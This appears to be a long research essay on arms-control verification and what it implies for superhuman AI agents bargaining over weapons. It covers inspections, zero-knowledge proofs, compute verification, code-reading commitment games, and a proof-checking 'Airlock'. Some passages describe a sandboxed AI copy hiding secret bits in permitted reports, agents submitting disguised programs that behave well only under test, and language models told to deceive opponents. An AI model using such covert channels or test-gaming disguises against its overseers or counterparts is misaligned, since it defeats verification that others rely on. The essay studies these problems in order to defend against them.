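In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the intermediate-range missile treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001, by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Withdrawal was Iklé's restorative response. It freed the United States to build such missiles, but it also freed Russia from the ban and left it with the missile it had tested.

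Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to carry out chemical attacks. The organisation that implements the convention can inspect, and its members can suspend a violator's privileges. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Syria lost some of its rights under the convention. That happened only in 2021, and it was a minor penalty for a government fighting for survival.

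Koch and colleagues compare Krasnoyarsk with three other cases: Germany after Versailles, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. Only the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected. In the other three, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the enforcers did about stopping it. Koch and colleagues chose cases in which someone had cheated, so their study is of little use for estimating how often the prospect of detection prevents cheating. They do find that fear of detection and its consequences restrained Germany and Iraq somewhat.

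### Punishment that costs the punisher

The victim of a violation usually loses a lot by punishing the violator. Suppose the victim loses 5 by punishing but undoes damage worth 3. Once the violation has happened, punishing leaves the victim worse off by 2, so it would rather let the violation go. A violator that knows this will ignore the threat, even if the punishment would hurt it badly. The victim might still punish to prevent future violations. Punishing is worth the net loss of 2 if letting this violation go would raise by more than 10 percentage points the chance of another that does damage worth 20. But this deters the violator only if it believes the victim reasons this way.

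A subtler problem is that the surplus is still available after B cheats. In the earlier example, ending the deal leads to a war that destroys 4 of the 20 units at stake, so when A catches B, both would do better to renew the deal than to fight. If B expects A to renew it on the same terms, B loses nothing by getting caught. Even if B receives the whole surplus, which makes the deal worth 5 to it, a period of arming then gains it 0.95 × 0.05 × (11 − 5) − 0.05 = 0.235 on average, so B will cheat however good the monitoring is.

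A could insist on worse terms for B the second time, but those terms would still have to give B enough to make it comply. Reagan signed a treaty nine months after calling compliance a precondition, which looks like forgiveness of this kind. The new treaty was valuable to the United States, so refusing it would have hurt the United States too.

Superhuman agents might be even more tempted than governments to forgive cheating, because they would see clearly that punishment was wasteful and could probably draft a new agreement very quickly. An angry or stubborn government may punish cheating even when doing so hurts its own interests, which makes its threats easier to believe.

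### When several parties could punish

If one party breaks an agreement among many, each of the others may hope that someone else will punish it. Suppose each of them gains 10 if at least one punishes the violator, and each one that punishes gives up 4. A single victim would certainly punish. With two or more, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes with some probability, and the chance that nobody does rises with the number of victims.

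| Possible punishers | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |

How much this matters depends on what the violator has to gain. A violator that gains 4 if nobody acts and loses 12 if someone does would comply even with ten possible punishers. One that gains 24 would comply with two or five, but cheat with ten.

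Real coalitions also struggle to enforce agreements because violations don't harm all their members equally. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian members showed little in stopping Iraq's. Several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq after a few years. Even Britain and France, close allies, disagreed for much of the 1920s about enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, and Germany exploited their differences.

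Koch and colleagues think that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce. America's allies were sceptical that the Krasnoyarsk violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues doubt that they would have kept up the pressure for six years. Their evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because only one of their four cases was purely bilateral.

An international body doesn't necessarily ensure that violations are punished. The IAEA can report a violation, but it leaves punishment to the Security Council and its members. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections and sanctions followed, but the agreement that limited the programme came only in 2015, and the United States left it three years later.

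### What would believable commitments cure?

Many of these failures happen because a party would benefit if others believed it would inspect or punish, but would rather not do so when the time comes. If it could bind itself in a way that others could check, perhaps by letting them read its code, its later reluctance wouldn't matter.

The inspector's problem would be the easiest to solve through commitment, because the inspector has to commit only to an inspection rate. In the example, doing so reduces its loss to about a quarter of what it would be without commitment. A victim that would otherwise forgive a violation could bind itself to respond, which would make its threat believable even if the punishment would also harm the victim. If the threat worked, the victim would never have to carry it out.

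Several punishers could agree in advance on who will act, or each could promise to do its share if the others do theirs. The promises would have to be conditional, because a party that bound itself to act alone would give the others a reason to do nothing. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* proposed a simpler version of this idea before the Senate had approved that treaty, in which the United States would make sure that it would respond effectively and proportionately to Soviet violations. Koch and colleagues also want governments to decide on responses before they sign, but admit that this may be technically and politically difficult.

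Commitment would not help a victim that has no effective way to respond. In the example with λ = 0.5, A is already certain to end the deal and fight, and B cheats anyway because it will probably have a large enough advantage by then. A might try to deter B by binding itself to do something even more destructive, but B could also bind itself to retaliate against any punishment. The two commitments could then conflict, like the incompatible demands described earlier.

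False alarms are another danger. Coe and Vaynman's model has none, so a state that keeps the deal is never punished for cheating. Suppose an agent checks its rival once a month and wrongly sees a violation 1 per cent of the time. If it has bound itself to end the agreement automatically when it sees a violation, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the agreement will end within a year even if the rival complies. The agents would want the commitment to include a second check or a proportionate first response, though either would give a real violator more time.

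Better verification can make this choice harder. O'Neill explains in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that suspicious evidence from a reliable system deserves more trust, but the other side is also less likely to have cheated. Suppose a poor system catches 80 per cent of violations and gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, and the rival cheats 20 per cent of the time. Then 80 per cent of its alarms are real. A better system catches 99 per cent of violations with 1 per cent false alarms, and deters the rival so well that it cheats only 0.5 per cent of the time. Only 33 per cent of this system's alarms are real. The better system prevents far more cheating, but an agent committed to punishing every alarm would usually be punishing an innocent rival.

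If the agents act for states, the commitment has to bind the state. An agent could prove that it would recommend sanctions, or even that it would launch a response automatically, but a government that could switch the agent off could still forgive the violation. Governments would have good reasons to keep that power in case of a false alarm, and a rival would know they had kept it.

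## Would agents still refuse inspections that expose their weaknesses?

Inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon also see the guards, the runways and anything else at the site. A party may therefore keep them out even if it has no such weapon. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. The inspecting side needs enough access to deter cheating, but if it learns too much, it may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

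Suppose A inspects B, and B will comply only if A has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it cheating. The deal is worth 10 to A, so A will keep it only if attacking is worth less than 10. The table compares what happens when B's other secrets are at the inspected sites and when they are elsewhere.

| Access B grants | Chance of catching cheating | Value to A of attacking, secrets elsewhere | Value to A of attacking, secrets at the same sites |
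|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| A few declared factories | 40% | 7 | 9 |
| All weapons factories | 70% | 8 | 11 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 95% | 9 | 14 |

If B's secrets are elsewhere, a deal is possible with access to all weapons factories or with access anywhere. If they are at the same sites, no level of access works, because the first two levels would reveal too little cheating and the last two would make attacking worth more to A than the deal.

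When A is more tempted to attack, B also becomes harder to deter from cheating, because the surplus from which A rewards B for complying shrinks. In the earlier example where one period of arming had a 20 per cent chance of success, A needed a 36 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If access raised A's expected value from war from 15 to 17 and left B's unchanged, the surplus would fall from 4 to 2 and A would need a 97 per cent chance of detection. If A's expected value rose to 17.1, even certain detection would not deter B.

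The trade-off is more severe when inspectors have to look near other secrets to find the forbidden item. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small enough to happen at any military base, so inspectors would have to see many bases. Superhuman agents might face a severe trade-off too, because the same data centre could run forbidden research, permitted research and the agent's own defences. A rival that reads an agent's code to learn its intentions may also learn the worst bargain the agent would accept and how to hack the agent.

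### Palaces, stockpiles and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings, which they chose because they differed so much in period, weapons and government. In each, they used official records and histories to find out how leaders judged the temptation to cheat, their own ability to monitor without access, and the danger of inspections.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled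 his personal security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Iraq's security, it would have had no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. That seems too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to refuse permanent inspections.

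Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers worried especially that France, a friendly country, might realise Britain could not keep its promise to defend it against Germany. The United States did not want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines. Officials knew inspections could work, because even the French accepted that close supervision of Germany had worked. But officials still refused the same supervision at home, and the talks on armies and air forces failed.

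The talks on intermediate-range missiles are the most informative case, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over the same weapons. From 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Under the resulting treaty, inspectors could also tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

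The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted a treaty and may therefore have found the risks of inspection easier to accept. So the second round shows that cleverer inspections helped, but not that they were enough by themselves.

Coe and Vaynman calculated from a dataset of national military capabilities that the arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. This shows how important the settings were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments that dislike inspections for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse, so the Admiralty's warning, which was advice to ministers, is better evidence than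 a public statement.

### Devices that show only a green light

The parties could ask an outsider to inspect them and report only whether each is complying. Both would have to trust the outsider to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's infiltration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

An information barrier uses a machine to do the same job. The machine measures a secret object such as a warhead, analyses the data out of sight, and shows a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) why such machines are hard to trust. The host, who owns the warhead, has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing, while the inspector has to be sure that it takes real measurements and doesn't just switch on the green light. The host usually keeps the machine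 between inspections and could tamper with it then. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues report in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that building a barrier both sides trust has so far proved difficult.

The two sides also have to choose what the machine checks. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on checks of a few agreed properties, such as whether an object contained more than a minimum mass of plutonium. But a host that knows the thresholds knows exactly which fakes would pass. Comparing each object with a real warhead is more reliable, but the machine then has to handle much more sensitive data.

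Superhuman agents could examine such a machine far more thoroughly than human engineers can. They could also hide a flaw in it more cleverly.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and, for each pair, pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. If Alice had rigged one pair, he would miss it only one time in ten. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two buckets of the remaining pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work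 out what that number was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

In 2014 the same three researchers published a version for warheads. It uses neutrons, which pass through some materials more easily than others and so produce an image of what is inside. In the form that Philippe and colleagues describe, the detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons create bubbles that anyone can count without electronics. The inspection works as follows:

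1. The two sides agree on a total that every detector should show at the end, such as 1,200 bubbles.
2. With the inspector absent, the host preloads each detector with the agreed total minus what a genuine warhead would add. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in a particular detector, the host preloads it with 700.
3. The host presents several warheads and an equal number of preloaded detector sets. One warhead is a reference that the inspector already believes is genuine, perhaps because it came from a missile that the inspector picked.
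4. The inspector decides at random which detector set goes with which warhead.
5. The host exposes each warhead to the neutron beam while both sides check the beam's strength.
6. Both sides count the bubbles. If a warhead matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200.
7. The inspector tests some of the detectors again to make sure that they work.

The random variation in the counts doesn't reveal the design either, because a total of 1,200 varies by the same amount whether it combines 700 and 500 or 300 and 900. The inspector could have produced the same readings without a warhead, so even a superhuman agent could learn nothing about the design from them.

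A host could try to pass off fake warheads as real by preloading detectors to match them. Suppose it presents nine fakes and the genuine reference, along with ten detector sets, nine that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. It avoids a mismatch only if the inspector happens to pair the reference with its matching set, which has a 10 per cent chance. If a mismatch also has a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice, the host goes undetected 19 per cent of the time. A second independent round would reduce that to about 4 per cent.

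Philippe and colleagues tested the method on a row of aluminium and steel cubes. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the readings were consistent with a uniform 1,200. The test easily detected fakes that reversed the pattern or added or removed a steel cube. A fake with one steel cube swapped for aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would give readings at least that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector would have caught it with a threshold that rejects 5 per cent of genuine objects, but not with one that rejects only 1 per cent. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues propose a rival method that also aims to check a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either.

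In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal. They point out that the method shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, the inspector may confirm a row of empty containers as matches. Someone also has to guard the reference between inspections.

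Marleau and colleagues were also concerned about leaks. A failed test reveals part of the preload, and if the beam never came on, the detectors would reveal all of it. An object slightly out of position begins to reveal its edges. Suppose the misalignment adds five bubbles to a count of 1,200. A single reading varies by about 35 bubbles, which hides the error, but averaging 430 readings would reduce the noise to a third of the error. A superhuman analyst might need fewer readings if it combined data from many detectors, so the host would still have to limit how many readings the inspector keeps.

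### Proving facts about computations

Agreements about AI could use similar methods to check what a data centre has computed. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of these agreements. They think states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious work. In one scheme, special-purpose hardware would record what the chips do, and a data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the records without disclosing them. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verification for weapons that carry AI.

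*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes tapping the network and rerunning some of the computations to check that they match what the owner declared. Each side would use computers it trusts, and the two sides would compare results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the proposal, would replace the reruns with zero-knowledge proofs if such proofs became practical.

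Such proofs have limits that more intelligence would not remove. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory or an expert's judgment. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes every one of a long list of laboratory tests, but won't reveal its structure. A dishonest company could pick any molecule and behave exactly as if the laboratory had passed it. To detect this, a buyer would have to ask the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. The paper proves that no method can always get around this problem, even if both sides have much more time than the original computation took. The paper's proof treats the test results as random, but real results have patterns, so some real claims may be easier to check privately.

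The problem disappears if the laboratory signs its results cryptographically, because the company can then prove that it holds a signed pass for every test without showing the molecule. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and the buyer has to trust the laboratory to sign only true results. If an arms agreement required checking whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, the check might also depend on experiments or expert judgment, in which case the parties would need a trusted third party.

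The claim being proved can also reveal too much. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one system fits the public description of what the owner is proving, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct the system. Rivals therefore have to choose questions they can answer without revealing too much.

### Secrets for a rival that has bound itself

The other approach lets the rival learn the secret but prevents the rival from using it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that reveal private information only to counterparts that have made suitable commitments.

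In the earlier example of war caused by private information, an armed B fights when A demands 0.65 of the prize. B expects to get 0.6 from the war, and A expects 0.2. Both would prefer a settlement that gave B 0.7 and A 0.3, so B would like to prove its strength.

In a complication from Di Giovanni and Clifton, B has a weak point in one of two places. A won't attack it on a guess, because A would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But an inspection that proved B's strength would also show A where the weak point was. If a surprise attack would lower B's payoff by 0.25, allowing the inspection would leave B with 0.45, so B prefers war. If A first binds itself to accept the settlement and leave the weak point alone, B can safely allow the inspection.

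Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can sustain any jointly possible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could get while the others were punishing it. Each agent submits a commitment device, a rule that determines what it reveals and does based on the other agents' rules. If all the rules match, the agents tell each other their secrets and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits a different rule, the others share their secrets with each other but not with that agent, and punish it. The outcomes that can be sustained this way include efficient agreements that the agents might not reach if they could only choose between disclosing unconditionally and staying silent.

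The theorem assumes that:

- the devices really bind the agents that submit them;
- the agents can read one another's devices;
- an agent can withhold information but cannot disclose anything false;
- the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is;
- they share a source of randomness that they all trust.

Even then, the theorem doesn't predict which outcome A and B will choose. They could still bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in the earlier example of miscoordination.

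The agents do not need identical rules if they can accept a small risk of exploitation. Di Giovanni and Clifton also construct a program that cooperates with other programs that cooperate with it, whatever their code. The programs simulate one another, which could go on forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. If that chance is 1 per cent, an agent that deviates can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

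An agent that shares its code to prove its commitments may also reveal its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They report only what each agent's device has decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents would also need to know that the copies were genuine.

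A superhuman copy might hide information in a permitted report. If the report gives B's share to three decimal places, a copy could encode almost ten bits by choosing among about a thousand possible values. A's copy needs only one bit to reveal which of two places is weak. The agents could prevent this by setting a rule in advance that determines the value, but they would also have to close every similar channel, including the timing of the report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a related problem in AI debates, where even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a great deal of hidden information.

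The box could also help states, because both sides can erase the copy that did the inspection, whereas human inspectors remember what they have seen. Iraq might have been more willing to admit an inspector to a palace if it could have watched the inspector report one word and then be erased. But as with information barriers, the host would need to be sure that the copy had sent nothing else, and the inspecting state would need to be sure that the host had not altered it.

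### When the same data reveal more

Daley argues that better analysis can make the trade-off worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the data a state provides to prove its compliance. A series of brief reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst who combined these with satellite images and hiring records might learn still more. A rival can also store the data and study them years later with better software.

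Daley thinks this can create a feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival will infer provides less data. The rival becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more fearful. A better monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Better analysis has the same effect as moving down a row in the table above, but B doesn't have to grant any more access. If B's secrets are away from the inspected sites, this makes a deal possible with less access than before. If they are at the inspected sites, A catches more cheating, but attacking also becomes worth more than the deal. So whether better analysis helps depends on whether the data reveal more about compliance or about weaknesses. Daley's warning applies most to broad records of power use and chip activity, which reveal a lot about both.

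The concern that future analysts could extract secrets from inspection records is weaker for a perfectly flat neutron reading, which contains nothing for them to find. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own records reveal. He wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from other information in a way the inspected party can check. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he doubts that anyone has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

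Some cryptographic protection also depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve. The signed-results method, for example, relies on hash functions, which turn any file into a short code, and fails if someone can find two files with the same code. Superhuman agents might break some functions that humans consider safe, so an agent that expected its rival to keep the records would want a generous safety margin.

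### Would the inspector use what it learned?

The technical part of the trade-off is showing compliance without revealing anything else. The missile-factory sensor and the neutron test show that people can sometimes do this, and superhuman agents should be able to do it more often. They could also move forbidden and sensitive work to separate sites, though a rival would still want to check that nothing forbidden was happening at the sensitive ones.

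No filter can help when compliance is the weakness, because if B proves that it has not built a weapon, A learns that B does not have it. A party that relies on a bluff about having the weapon therefore cannot allow an honest inspection. Iraq is a disputed example. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons, but Coe and Vaynman reject this as an explanation for Iraq's obstruction, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports it.

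The rest of the trade-off comes from A's incentive to use what it learns. B's weak point is dangerous only because A might attack it. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a commitment problem. If A could bind itself not to exploit its access, B could accept an inspection that revealed far more than the agreement required. A would have to remain bound for as long as the information was useful, and B would also have to worry that A might share it.

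If every party could perceive and reason without limit, B would gain nothing by refusing inspections, because its rival A would already know its weaknesses. B would no longer face a trade-off between allowing inspections and hiding its weaknesses, but it would be no safer, because A would still attack if it expected to gain. B would have to repair its weaknesses instead. Disclosure is less dangerous when the owner can repair a weakness before its rival can exploit it. An agent might fix a software flaw in minutes, while Britain would have needed much longer to rebuild its stocks.

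When agents act for states, limiting what an agent can report is usually safer than relying on its promise not to exploit the secrets it learns. Even if the agent keeps its promise, its government could learn a secret from it and order someone else to attack. If the agent reports only whether the other side is complying, and both sides then erase the agent, the government never learns the secret.

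## Could agents prove their promises by letting others read their code?

When an agent promises not to build a weapon next year, an inspector cannot check the decision today because the agent has not yet made it. A software agent might, however, be able to show the inspector the code that will make the decision. If the code cannot change and a rival can understand it, the commitment problem becomes one of examining something that already exists, which superhuman agents should be good at.

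### Programs that read each other

The two ambitious agents described earlier face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each values being the only one with the weapon at 5, neither having it at 4, both having it at 2, and being the only one without it at 0. Each does better by building it whatever the other does, so both build it and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if neither did.

Suppose each agent hands the decision to a program, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. The agents are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, described a program that refrains from building if the other program's text exactly matches its own, and otherwise builds. The table shows what agent A gets from pairings of this copy-checker and two simpler programs.

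| A's program | B's program never builds | B's program always builds | B's program is the copy-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always builds | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy-checker | 5 | 2 | 4 |

If B submits the copy-checker, A gets 4 by submitting the same program and at most 2 by submitting anything else, because any change to the text makes B's program build. B is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch. The agents are as ambitious as before, but neither can now build while the other refrains. Two programs that always build are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

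The copy-checker is fragile, because one extra space in the code ruins the match. Agents could agree on an exact text in advance, but the copy-checker would still build when facing a program that did the same thing with different code.

### How a proof avoids an endless regress

A more robust program examines what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied such programs in 2014, as did Andrew Critch and colleagues in 2022, with limits on the length of proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that builds by default and refrains only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will refrain. Nothing can trick it into refraining alone, because sound rules of proof let it prove only true statements.

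The outcome is less obvious when two suspicious programs meet. A's program needs a proof that B's will refrain, but B's will refrain only if it finds a proof that A's will. Despite this circularity, both refrain, because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then you can prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the theorem to explain cooperation between programs.

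Here the statement is "both programs refrain", and the argument runs as follows:

1. If "both programs refrain" had a proof, each program would find it and refrain. This is clear from their code.
2. Take a sentence L that reads "if L has a proof, then both programs refrain". Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
3. Suppose L has a proof. The programs' rules of proof can confirm that it does, and combining this with L itself gives a proof that both programs refrain. By step 1, both refrain.
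4. So if L has a proof, both programs refrain. But that is exactly what L claims, so steps 1 to 3 have just proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs refrain.

The argument is finite, so the programs will find it if their limit on proof length is high enough. It works only if step 1 is true of the programs, which rules out a program that always builds, since that program would build no matter what proof it found.

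Small differences in design can reverse the outcome. A trusting program refrains unless it finds a proof that the other will build. Two trusting programs both build, although their rule sounds friendlier, because the same argument now proves that both will build. When a suspicious program meets a trusting one, the suspicious one builds and the trusting one refrains. Duclaux and colleagues proved this, settling an open problem. Swapping "build" and "refrain" throughout the suspicious program gives the trusting one, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length. One program must therefore build while the other refrains. The suspicious program never refrains when the other builds, so it must be the one that builds.

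Some limits would remain however intelligent the agents were. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. An agent that wants others to trust it would therefore have to submit a program simple enough for them to analyse. It can also be hard to prove that a search found nothing. If A's program refrains only because its own search failed, B's program may need a proof longer than its limit to show that A's will refrain. Whether such proofs fit within the limit depends on an unsolved question about proof length.

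### How much do the programs have to see?

Real agents would rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when programs learn only part of it. They took eight programs, including the suspicious one, the trusting one and programs that always cooperate or always defect, and worked out what each pair would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1.

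With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In one, both players always cooperated; in another, both always defected; and in the third, they both cooperated 61 per cent of the time. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every randomly started population ended in full cooperation.

To model partial transparency, they replaced the opponent's code with a signal, from which each program estimated the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with caution 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing a program with which it would cooperate under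 full transparency.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8, with a signal based on the programs' behavior, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At caution 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 with a signal based on the similarity of the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

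These thresholds come from eight hand-picked programs in one game, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a real agent's mind a rival would need to read. They also rest on a convention for handling pairs of programs whose outcome depends on the unsolved question about proofs. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but no single threshold separated it from defection. The finding about caution seems more likely to apply to real agents, since an agent that fears a fatal mistake will need to see more before it cooperates.

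Duclaux and colleagues also prove that a partial view of a program can be worthless. Suppose each agent can replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but does whatever the agent wants. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the original game without code-reading, so two ambitious agents will both build. This is true however much of the program the rival sees. For example, if a rival only tests how a program responds to certain situations, an agent can submit one that behaves perfectly in those situations and differently in all others.

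### Language models as players

Early attempts to play such games in practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had several models read the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent accuracy when the code did not show the strategies' names. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when random strings replaced nearly every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that made random choices.

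Even imperfect reading can support cooperation. Suppose that each of two programs refrains from building if it judges that the other is cooperative, and that each judges correctly with probability *r*, independently of the other. With the values from the first table, each agent expects *r*² + *r* + 2. An agent that switched to always building would expect 5 − 3*r*. Switching is worse for the agent if *r* is above about 65 per cent. At 88 per cent, it would expect 3.65 if it didn't switch and 2.36 if it did.

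However, nobody had written the 239 strategies to fool a reader. A cheater would choose the program its rival was most likely to misread. In the same example, a disguised program that always built would be worth submitting if it fooled the rival more than about 55 per cent of the time. Newer models presumably read code better than o4-mini did, but they may also write better disguises.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten rounds, and after every round each copy could see its opponent's previous code and rewrite its own. The deceivers did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate competition over many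 generations. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the models learned to react to past play. These games are therefore better evidence about reputation than about program equilibrium, and reputation is less useful when a single betrayal could be decisive.

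Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player could share a sum equally or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied the deciding player's strategy to make the choice. The winning strategy shared only with players that would share with it, and eight of the nine strategies, including itself, shared with it. Always sharing came eighth and never sharing came last. When two such conditional strategies meet, their rules are equally consistent with both sharing or both keeping everything. The language model chose sharing, but different agents might not make the same choice.

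No player in Glass's tournament could write one strategy and follow another, because the model always applied the text it was given. A treaty between real agents would need some other way to ensure that each agent follows the strategy it discloses.

### Allowing only actions that come with a proof

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a mechanism that makes an agent keep an agreement without anyone inspecting its mind. The agent runs inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock, and can act on what the contract protects only by requesting an operation from the Airlock. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the operation keeps the agreed terms in every outcome that a model of the operation allows. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the operation only if the proof is valid. Because proofs are easy to check even when they are hard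 to find, a simple checker can control a much more intelligent agent.

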